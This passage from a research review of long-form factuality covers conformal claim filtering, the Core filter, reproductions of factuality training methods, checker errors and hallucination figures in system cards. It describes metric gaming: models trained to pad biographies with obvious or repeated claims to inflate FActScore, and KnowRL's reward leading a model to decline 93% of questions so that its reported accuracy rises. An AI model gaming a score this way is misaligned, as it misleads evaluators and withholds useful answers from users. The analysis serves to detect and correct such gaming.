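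This result is close to what the scoring formula predicts. The researchers used F1@K to choose the cut-off. When an answer has fewer supported claims than the target, adding a claim raises the expected F1@K if the claim's probability of being supported is more than half the current score. The trained models mostly scored between 50 and 80 out of 100 on these tests, which puts the threshold between 0.25 and 0.4. The match is loose because the cut-off applies to the share of supported claims in a step, not the probability that a single claim is supported. The paper instead justifies its cut-off by assigning a fixed gain to each true statement and a fixed loss to each false one. On that reasoning, a cut-off of 0.4 implies that a false statement does only two thirds as much harm as a true one does good.

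### A cut-off with a statistical guarantee

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a way to choose a cut-off that, unlike those above, guarantees a limit on how often finished answers contain an error. It applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a set of checked examples to turn almost any score into a rule with a known error rate. The user picks α, the share of answers that may contain an error, and the method finds a cut-off that gives at least a 1 − α chance that every remaining claim is true.

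Suppose a developer has nine questions, and people have checked every claim in the model's answers to them. Each answer has a safe cut-off, the lowest one that removes all of its false claims. In order, the nine safe cut-offs are

0.30, 0.42, 0.51, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70, 0.76, 0.84, 0.93.

With n checked questions, the rule uses the safe cut-off in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If there are nine questions and the developer allows errors in 20% of answers (α = 0.2), that is position 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is 0.84.

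The guarantee follows from how the safe cut-offs rank. If a new question comes from the same source as the nine, its safe cut-off is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. There is an 80% chance that it is among the eight lowest, in which case a cut-off of 0.84 removes all of the question's false claims. This holds even if the confidences aren't calibrated or the claims aren't independent. Worse confidences just raise the safe cut-offs, so the filter removes more claims.

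The filter keeps claims 1 to 4 of the ten-claim list. Claim 4 was false in the earlier example, so this answer would be one of the permitted failures. If the developer allows errors in only 10% of answers, the rule moves to position 9, the cut-off rises to 0.93, and the filter keeps two claims. At 5%, the rule requires a tenth cut-off, but there are only nine, so the only safe course is to delete every claim. Stricter targets therefore need more checked questions.

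The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. If their probabilities are right and the claims are independent, the four surviving claims have a 71% chance of all being true, below the 80% target. Easier questions would make up for this, so a developer could meet the target overall and still miss it on every question about an obscure person. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues extended the method in 2024 so that the guarantee also holds within groups of prompts.

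Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets, checking the claims by hand. They scored a claim by generating five more answers and counting how many contained it. About a quarter of the original biographies had no errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. Removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by 15 percentage points on questions that people had typed into Google, and removing a tenth did the same on mathematics problems.

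The remaining text is less specific. For example, a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth but kept the statements that he wrote for a leading Canadian newspaper and taught at several universities. Opinions could also remain, because subjective statements counted as correct.

### When the filter leaves little, or the guarantee breaks

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it satisfies the guarantee. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) points out that a rule can meet its target by discarding most claims but be of little practical use.

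Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. They gave models a reference text for each question, filtered the answers, and measured how often anything remained and whether it was enough to answer the question. At strict targets, the filter often left answers empty or uninformative, and it removed many true claims with every scoring method they tried.

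A filter that scores claims more accurately removes fewer true ones, but using a larger model did not reliably improve the scoring. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scored claims as well as the version with 32 billion. A small model trained only to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat the language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation. However, it had the reference text to compare against, which a model answering from memory would not have.

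The guarantee fails when new answers differ from the checked ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using Mohri and Hashimoto's annotated GPT-4 outputs and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. Some scorers still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims. These scorers behaved differently with other models.

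They also replaced between a tenth and a half of the true claims with false ones that a model might plausibly have written. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding similar false claims to the checked examples restored the guarantee only when there were enough of them, and more answers were then left empty. In practice, a developer would not know how many to add.

A confidence cut-off set using a model's old answers is not guaranteed to work on the answers it writes after training, because the reward changes which claims the model makes and how confident it sounds. If the model has learned to attach high confidence to guesses, more of them will pass the old cut-off. The developer would have to check a new set of answers after each round of training.

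The original filter judges each claim separately, so it can delete a step in a calculation and keep the conclusion that depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning, where the remaining steps have to make sense together.

Deleting a claim also discards any part of it that was correct. Mohri and Hashimoto describe a general method that makes claims less specific, so that a model unsure of the farm where Abraham Lincoln was born could still name the state, but their working version only deletes claims. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) instead adjusts how specific each claim is. It cites Selective Abstraction, another 2026 method, as evidence that making a claim vaguer can work better than removing it. CURE's Haymarket example similarly changed "two" demonstrators to "several". However, a score that checks only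 whether claims are supported doesn't limit how vague they can become, so a sentence like "The song was released" would pass almost any cut-off.

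## Tests of the scoring tools

FActScore can also give full credit to nearly empty sentences such as "The song was released." In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write mostly sentences like this, then built a filter to stop such text from scoring well.

### Padding FActScore on purpose

The researchers wrote sample biographies in two styles. One states the obvious, for instance that the French footballer Adil Rami can move and has some reputation. The other repeats an easy fact, for instance saying in about twenty ways that Emmett Skilton comes from New Zealand. The researchers had Mistral-7B, a small open model, produce more texts like these, then fine-tuned both it and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, on those texts.

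| Model | Style of biography | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2 | Obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2 | Repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

GPT-2 has very little information about most people, but by stating obvious facts it scored 28 points higher on FActScore than ordinary Mistral-7B biographies. Repetition helped it less, and Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs some information about a person before it can repeat it.

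Core runs after an answer is split into claims and before the claims are checked. It first uses an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, to test whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from, and it limits the share of claims that don't. It then uses the same kind of model to compare every pair of claims. If one claim implies the other, Core can keep only one of them.

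To choose between them, Core gives each claim c a weight of −log P(c | h). Here h is a stock statement that fits almost anyone with a biography, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous", and P is a model's estimate of how likely the claim is once h is known. Core uses whichever stock statement gives the smallest weight. A claim with a probability of 0.98 has a weight of 0.02, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Core also subtracts a small constant, which pushes obvious claims below zero. It then solves

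maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ, with xᵢ = 0 or 1, and xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i implies claim j or the reverse,

where xᵢ is 1 if claim i stays. Given "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969", it keeps the longer claim. The weights only decide which claims reach the checker. After that, every surviving claim counts equally.

The filter also catches one form of guessing. If a model writes that a coin landed on both heads and tails, ordinary splitting gives credit for whichever half is right. Core keeps the impossible combined claim instead, so the score is zero. This depends on the splitter producing the combined claim, so two conflicting birth years in separate sentences would probably both pass the filter.

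In another test, the researchers took clean biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims, and appended sentences from the padding models. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies outscored the clean ones on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

Core removes obvious and repeated claims, which are only some kinds of filler. A correct statement about immigration law in a biography of Leon Wildes is neither, so it would pass unless the evaluator also turned on Core's optional relevance check. The filter can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, it cut the score of Mistral-7B's answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and without human labels it is hard to say how much of that drop was deserved.

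### Five training methods under one scorer

Amatya and colleagues examined methods designed to make models more factual, unlike the padding models, which were built to cheat. They reran the training for five of these methods: FLAME and FactAlign, which train on stored answers that a checker has ranked or labelled, and KnowRL, FAITH and the method of Chen and colleagues at Meta, which use reinforcement learning. The five original papers used different test sets, models and metrics.

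None of the five fully reproduced its published results in its original setup. FLAME's gain in factuality held up, but its claim of no loss in helpfulness did not. A judge preferred its answers to those of a conventionally trained model 38% of the time, compared with a published 51%. FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points on F1@100, but a version retrained without part of the original data scored 2.6 points below it.

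KnowRL shows how a score can rise while a model gets worse. Its reward gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An attempt with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 on average, so declining earns more when p is below two thirds. The released KnowRL model declined 93% of 500 short factual questions, up from 10% before training. Its right answers fell from nine to two, but its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the metric leaves out declined questions.

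For a fair comparison, Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and scored the long answers with VeriScore. They scored the answers again after a language model removed irrelevant claims.

| Training method | Biographies: claims | Biographies: precision | After relevance filter | General questions: claims | General questions: precision | After relevance filter |
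|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 29.4 | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 26.6 | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 28.1 | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 33.1 | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 25.4 | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant, both on biographies. One was FAITH's improvement in filtered precision, which is an artefact of answers about one word long. The other was Chen and colleagues' method's gain of 0.017 in filtered F1@K. This gain is no longer significant if K is 23 instead of 20.

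Excluding FAITH, the relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions. The untrained model's precision fell about as much as that of the trained models, so much of this filler was there before any factuality training.

That affects how to read the earlier finding that Chen and colleagues' reward rises with the number of filler claims. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the retrained model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84 for factuality. The judge's preference can add only 0.1, too little to outweigh a score like that. But 36% of this model's biographies contained filler, the lowest rate among the methods with long answers, which ranged up to 46%. Filler clearly raises the reward, but the experiment doesn't show that the model learned to write more of it.

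The run used only a tenth of the original training steps, which may have been too few. It also adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so it is weak evidence about whether the published gains are real. Each method had only one training run, on one 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers had to replace several components that the original teams never released.

### Same answers, different scores

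The length of training doesn't affect the comparison between scorers, because the answers stay fixed. Amatya and colleagues recalculated F1@K with the values of K that different pools of models would have produced. For the untrained model's biographies, the score fell from 0.44 at K = 5 to 0.33 at K = 29. At K = 20, the best and worst of the models with long answers differed by only 0.05. The ranking hardly changed with K, so comparisons within one study are fairly safe, but a score copied from another paper may differ because of K by more than any method gained.

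Changing the evidence did alter the ranking. When the researchers checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims the web had supported. The model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it, so someone who had used only Wikipedia would have concluded that the training worked.

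Two runs of the extraction step on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Scores also depend on how the evaluator treats answers with no claims. FAITH's precision on general questions is 10% if the evaluator scores such answers as zero, and 78% if the evaluator leaves them out.

The way a tool splits sentences has an effect of similar size. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) rescored the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 models, changing only the methods of splitting and checking. The table gives average scores.

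| How the claims were prepared | Claims per biography | Claim checked alone | Claim checked with its context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| Split, then add missing context | 43.5 | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Add missing context, then split | 45.5 | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| Both in one step, short form of the claim | 36.0 | 35.9% | 51.6% |

Much of the difference comes from pronouns. A checker rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted it with Susan Sarandon's name in place of "she". In the one-step method, adding context changed about 16% of verdicts from false to true and about 3% from true to false. *VeriFact* (2025) also reports that FActScore's sentence-by-sentence extraction leaves many claims incomplete.

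The highest score in the table isn't necessarily the most accurate. A tool that adds context before splitting can insert "an American filmmaker" into several sentences about Quentin Tarantino and then extract that fact from each one. Even plain splitting produces incidental filler. For example, a sentence about Liam Neeson's role in *Schindler's List* yields the claims that *Schindler's List* is a film and that Steven Spielberg directed it. A model could therefore collect extra supported claims by mentioning famous things and describing them in passing.

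Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze also ran Core on these lists. It cut them from 36–45 claims to 20–24, but changed the precision scores of claims checked alone by less than 4 points, because the claims it removed were about as accurate as those it kept. The detail level would fall by almost half. So in ordinary text, overlapping claims distort recall at K far more than they distort precision.

### What checker errors do to the incentive

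All these scores also depend on the checker's accuracy. Two researchers in Amatya's group labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and found that 24 were not claims. They agreed with each other on 78% of the verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The relevance filter was likewise correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The measured fall in precision after filtering is therefore an upper limit, and the true fall could be closer to half that.

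A model trained on VeriScore's verdicts learns which claims the checker accepts, and the checker can reject a true claim. If it accepts half of an answer's claims, the audit's rates imply that it accepts about 73% of the claims it should accept and about 4% of those it should reject. The checker then accepts a claim that has probability p of being true with probability 0.73p + 0.04(1 − p).

The acceptance rate probably varies among true claims, because well-known facts appear on many web pages and obscure ones on few. The next table uses assumed rates of 0.99 for well-documented filler and 0.50 for an obscure fact. It shows the inclusion threshold under a fixed deduction of 0.6 per claim and under F1@8, for a model that has already written the first six claims of the ten-claim list.

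| Kind of claim | Chance of passing if true | Threshold at a cost of 0.6 | Threshold under F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented filler | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Average claim | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Obscure fact | 0.50 | never worth adding | 0.49 |

With a fixed penalty, the model should leave out the obscure fact even at full confidence. F1@K has a lower threshold, because checker errors also lower the current score, which the threshold depends on. But the obscure fact still has to be about twice as likely to be true as the filler. Since a model's confidence in its filler is nearly always very high, an imperfect checker favors general facts over specific ones even if the reward doesn't depend on length.

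Wider evidence reduces this bias. The checker in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) uses both Wikipedia pages and Google results, which should help it confirm some true claims that either source alone would miss. But more text is harder to judge. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as checkers on claims from chatbot answers to 85 questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect, when given only the deciding passage. When they had to find that passage among as many as ten pages, the weakest fell from 0.69 to 0.46 and GPT-5.1 fell from 0.77 to 0.70. VeriScore's checker also has to find the relevant text in its search results.

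Checkers can also favour guesses by marking unsupported claims as supported. When Niwa and colleagues showed the checkers the full answer around a claim, all four open models became much less accurate, while the two commercial models changed far less. One open model, LLM-jp-4, went from marking 54% of claims as supported to marking 93%, although the instructions told it to judge only the claim in question. A checker like that would accept most guesses, so even a penalty of 0.6 per claim would hardly discourage guessing.

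### Counting important claims for more

Even with a perfect checker, a trivial claim would count as much as the answer to the question. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a paragraph in reply to each of 6,733 queries, then make two damaged copies of each paragraph. One omits the most important fact and the other gets it wrong, for example by saying Geronimo was Sioux instead of Apache. On queries with a single correct answer, the originals scored 82.6% on FActScore, the copies missing the fact scored 82.8%, and the copies with the fact wrong scored 76.6%.

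Their alternative, VITAL, has GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and calculates precision over the vital claims only. Precision fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the key fact was wrong, but only to 72.2% when it was missing, because precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. To measure omissions, VITAL calculates recall against a separate list of vital facts drawn from source documents. Recall fell from 52.4% to 27.5% when the key fact was missing.

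This works less well for biographies and other open-ended requests, which have no single key fact. For these requests, GPT-4o labeled about 11 of 29 claims as vital, and falsifying one of them lowered vital precision by only 7 points.

*Beyond Precision* uses a graded scale instead. A language model gives each fact in the reference set two ratings from 1 to 5, one for relevance to the question and one for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. The tool rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with adjustable weights, to get the fact's importance. Recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers divided by the total importance of all the facts in the reference set.

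With all facts weighted equally, the six models tested covered little of the reference sets. Recall was 3% to 11% on biographies, 4% to 9% on prompts made from web documents, and 30% to 44% on LongFact. The paper concludes that models do better on precision than on recall, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision. Precision on biographies was only 6% to 14%, so the retrieved documents probably failed to support many true claims. Recall was higher when the reference sets contained only the few most important facts.

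Making more claims helped little on LongFact. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini made about 38, but Gemini's recall was only 1.8 points higher and its precision was 10 points lower.

Whether a reference set removes the reward for padding depends on the kind of padding. With supported filler claims from outside the set, it removes most of the gain, but some remains because precision still counts every supported claim equally. If the seven-claim answer with five supported claims covers 40% of the reference set by importance, its F1 is 0.51. Adding ten such filler claims raises precision and leaves recall unchanged, so F1 rises to 0.55. Under F1@8, the same filler would raise the score from 0.67 to 0.94.

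Weighting by importance has the opposite effect on guesses. If a missing fact accounts for a tenth of the total importance, guessing at it raises the expected score when the guess has more than a 22% chance of being right. If the fact accounts for a fifth, the threshold falls to 14%. Training a model on this score would therefore most encourage guesses about the facts that matter most to the reader, such as a cause of death or the outcome of a trial. Weighting precision by importance as well would increase the penalty for a wrong guess, and VITAL's precision over vital claims is one way to do that.

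Someone also has to choose the weights. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong commercial models answer the same question and gives more weight to claims that more of them mention. This avoids relying on one model's opinion, but a fact that only one model mentions gets the lowest weight, however useful it is. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues leave the source of the weights open because it depends on what users want.

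Checkers may also be least reliable on the claims that would count most. Human annotators judged that only a quarter of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' data answered the question directly. All six checkers were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on those claims than on supplementary ones, though the gap was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5, the most accurate overall, judged 77% of the supplementary claims correctly but only 67% of the direct answers.

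## Measurements of released systems

Developers publish error rates for their own models, mostly in system cards, the reports on safety and performance tests that accompany a launch. A card usually gives the share of claims or answers that were wrong, but rarely the number of claims. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a new model has a lower error rate because it makes more correct claims or because it makes fewer claims overall.

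### More attempts and more errors

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) covers reasoning models, which work through a question in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested them on PersonQA, a set of questions on public facts about people, and SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. The card gives each model's accuracy and hallucination rate. The two never add up to more than 1, so both are probably shares of all questions. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the model declined the rest.

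| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, o3 was more accurate than its predecessor o1 but had twice the hallucination rate. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which adds both right and wrong ones, but said the cause needed more research. On a short-answer test, making more claims mostly means attempting more questions. Compared with o1, o3 attempted another 29% of the PersonQA questions, and its right answers rose by 12 percentage points and its wrong ones by 17. The extra attempts raise the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 times the credit for a right one, which corresponds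 to an inclusion threshold of 0.41. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.22 on SimpleQA. These thresholds are rough because o3 is a different model and may also have given different answers to some questions that o1 attempted.

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a change in the other direction. The small model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of SimpleQA right and 26% wrong, compared with 24% and 75% for o4-mini. By the same subtraction, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions. Its accuracy was two points lower than o4-mini's, and its error rate was 49 points lower. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would still have ranked o4-mini higher.

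### Claims per answer in ChatGPT

For GPT-5, OpenAI also measured long answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access extracted the claims and checked them for errors. OpenAI published three measures for each model: the share of claims with an error of any size, the share of answers with at least one major error, and the number of correct claims per answer. The last column below is calculated from the first and third measures, assuming that the share of claims with an error was computed by pooling the claims from all answers.

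| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |

OpenAI presents gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and the faster gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. Each new model made about 1.3 fewer claims per answer than its predecessor. gpt-5-thinking made 0.5 fewer correct claims and 0.8 fewer incorrect ones per answer than o3. Deleting 1.3 claims at random from each o3 answer would have removed about 1.1 correct claims and fewer than 0.2 incorrect ones.

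To achieve its improvement over o3 only by leaving out doubtful claims, gpt-5-thinking would have needed to drop 70% of o3's errors while losing 6% of its correct claims. A filter that good has an AUROC of about 0.82, if we treat "keep" and "drop" as two levels of confidence. Liu and Wang's trained 8-billion-parameter model reached about 0.67. A larger model may well rank its claims better, but it seems more likely that gpt-5-thinking also got facts right that o3 got wrong, either from memory or by searching the web.

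In the faster pair, by contrast, the new model, gpt-5-main, made 13% fewer correct claims and 38% fewer incorrect ones. A filter with an AUROC of only 0.62 could produce the same reductions, so omission alone could account for the lower error rate. The figures don't rule out better knowledge, and they don't show whether the missing correct claims were filler or facts the user wanted.

People who checked the grader's claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be right about errors that the people had missed. With that much disagreement, an absolute error rate of 4.5% is uncertain. The comparison between models is more reliable, if the grader makes similar mistakes on all of them.

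OpenAI also ran the GPT-5 models on LongFact and on the biography questions from FActScore, using o3 to check the claims. It instructed o3 to list only claims relevant to the prompt, which should keep most off-topic filler out of the count. When the models had no web access, OpenAI found errors in 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's biographical claims and 24.2% of o3's. OpenAI reported no claim counts for these tests, so shorter biographies from gpt-5-thinking could explain part of the gap.

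### Later cards drop the count

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, still reported the two error rates but no longer reported the number of correct claims. It described GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors. In the launch announcement, OpenAI made the stronger claim that answers with errors were 30% less common than for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

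According to the news site Aigazine, the December card's charts show that 1.1% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 7.3% of its answers had a major error. The August figures for a model of the same name were 4.5% and 4.8%. If Aigazine read the charts correctly, the rate for claims fell by about three quarters while the rate for answers rose by about half. The prompts, the grader, the settings or the way of counting claims must have changed, so the two cards' rates can't be compared directly. The December figures also give a minimum for the number of claims per answer, which is missing from the card. Each answer with a major error contains at least one incorrect claim, so if the figures are right, the average answer must contain at least 7.3 ÷ 1.1, or about 6.6, claims.

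OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It reported that the new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. OpenAI's text doesn't give the size of that increase, but it can be estimated from the two percentages if errors are assumed to be independent. If "23% more likely to be correct" means that the error rate per claim fell by 23%, GPT-5.5 made roughly a quarter more claims. The number of incorrect claims per answer then hardly changed, so nearly all of the net increase was in correct claims. If accuracy rose by 23% instead, say from 70% to 86%, the number of claims must have more than doubled.

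Under the first interpretation, the result resembles Meta's run that rewarded precision and detail, where nearly all the added claims were supported but a judge liked the answers less. GPT-5.5 may have added useful facts or filler, and counting correct claims wouldn't distinguish the two either.

The choice of conversations also affects the comparison. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that a test built from conversations where older models failed should give any new model a small advantage, because none of the conversations were chosen for the new model's failures.

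For GPT-5.6 Sol, the next model, OpenAI no longer listed the error rate per claim. It listed two measures, whether the answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures, and OpenAI reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than Sol, especially at the fastest settings. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, still has a section on user-flagged conversations.

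| Model | Conversations | Error rate per claim | Error rate per answer | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Representative | Yes | Major errors | Correct claims per answer |
| GPT-5.2 | Representative | Yes | Major errors | No |
| GPT-5.5 | User-flagged | Change from GPT-5.4 | Change from GPT-5.4 | "More", without a figure in the text |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | No | Any error | No |
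| GPT-6 Astra | User-flagged | No | Any error | No |

A measure that fails an answer for any error favours short answers, so a claim count matters most in the newest cards, which don't report one. The second measure also favours saying less, because a model can avoid repeating a flagged error by not mentioning the subject.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures probably come from a test of misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, and so are probably not claim-level error rates. The benchmark is in the table of alignment results, and the text above the table describes such a test, on which Astra did about three times better. That is consistent with the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2.

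Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the announcement to show that Astra's reported rate also went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later back to 4.2%. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, objected that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

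### What extra length is worth

OpenAI publishes the length of answers on one test, HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations. A grader checks each answer against criteria written for that conversation. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI acknowledges that long answers can raise the score without being more useful, and since GPT-5.5 it has adjusted the scores for length.

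OpenAI set the length adjustment by running several of its models at different verbosity settings, which control how much a model writes, and fitting a straight line to the results. The penalty on HealthBench is 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. A 100-character sentence therefore has to add at least 0.6 points to be worth including.

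| Model | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

After the adjustment for length, GPT-5.1, which wrote the longest answers, drops from first place to last, and Astra rises from fifth to first. The size of the penalty is useful evidence, because changing a model's verbosity doesn't change its knowledge. But some of the added text presumably helped, and the adjustment removes the average gain from length whether or not the text was useful. It also penalizes a sound sentence as much as a doubtful one, as does the fixed penalty per claim in Liu and Wang's reward.

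Answer lengths make up slightly for the missing claim counts. Sol's answers on HealthBench were 24% shorter than GPT-5.5's, so its slightly lower error rate per answer on flagged conversations might come from writing less. Astra's answers were as long as Sol's, so brevity is a weaker explanation for Astra's larger improvement. Both inferences assume that the models' answer lengths compare similarly outside health questions.

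### Reasoning models and ordinary ones

o3 made more claims than o1, but the evidence that training a model to reason makes it say more and check less is mixed. Chen and colleagues at Meta compared released reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers. Alibaba's QwQ made more supported claims than Qwen 2.5 at lower precision, which is what a lower threshold for including claims would produce. DeepSeek-R1 had lower precision than DeepSeek-V3 and made fewer supported claims. A lower threshold can't explain DeepSeek-R1's result, because it should raise the number of supported claims or at worst leave it unchanged.

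OpenAI's figures are just as mixed. With web access, o3 and GPT-4o had nearly the same share of incorrect claims in ChatGPT conversations, and o3 made about one more correct claim per answer. Without web access, 24.2% of o3's biographical claims were wrong, compared with 5.6% of GPT-4o's. But gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model like o3, had a lower rate than either.

Comparisons of released models show which ones make both more claims and more errors. They can't show that a particular scoring formula caused this, because the models differ in size, training data and rewards, and developers disclose little about the rewards. The controlled training runs can test for that effect in small models.

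### Confidence in five chosen facts

None of these cards gives the model's confidence in each claim. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, from September 2026, reports it on a small scale for the 100 biographical claims by DeepSeek Flash mentioned earlier. Wikipedia supported 83 of them, contradicted five and left 12 undecided. The model's average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones, with an AUROC of 0.884.

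Average confidence over the 88 decided claims was about 0.91, and 94% of the claims were true, so the model was slightly underconfident overall. The confidence scores would still have given a reader little warning of the errors. One of the five false claims had a confidence of at least 0.90, and a cut-off of 0.8 would probably have let several of them through.

Five errors are too few for firm conclusions. Each false claim accounts for a fifth of the AUROC, so ranking one differently could change it by up to 0.2. The true error rate for such claims could plausibly be between about 2% and 13%. Because the number of claims per person was fixed, the model could also choose its safest facts, and the test didn't measure how many doubtful ones it would include if the number were left open.

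The automatic judge, Claude Sonnet 5, marked 20 claims as contradicted. The researchers checked these by hand and overturned 15 of the verdicts, which cut the number of claims counted as false to five. The judge saw only the first 30,000 characters of each Wikipedia article, whereas OpenAI's grader can search the web, but the result is still a reason to be careful with error rates that no one has checked by hand.

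The confidences also depended on the wording of the request for them. On 99 trivia questions, the researchers kept each model's answer fixed and asked for its confidence with two other wordings. The confidence crossed a cut-off of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

### Code review

Automated code review involves the same choice about whether to include doubtful claims, but the developer judges each one by fixing or dismissing the suspected bug. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early model trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Longer critiques could catch more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. In a later account of its code reviewer, OpenAI described favouring precision over recall.

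Time savings alone would justify only a low threshold for reporting suspected bugs. If checking a suspected bug takes ten minutes and catching a real one saves two hours, a report is worth making when it has more than about an 8% chance of being right. But developers may stop reading a reviewer that is wrong nine times out of ten, and they would then miss the real bugs too. Scoring each finding separately leaves out this loss because it affects the whole list.

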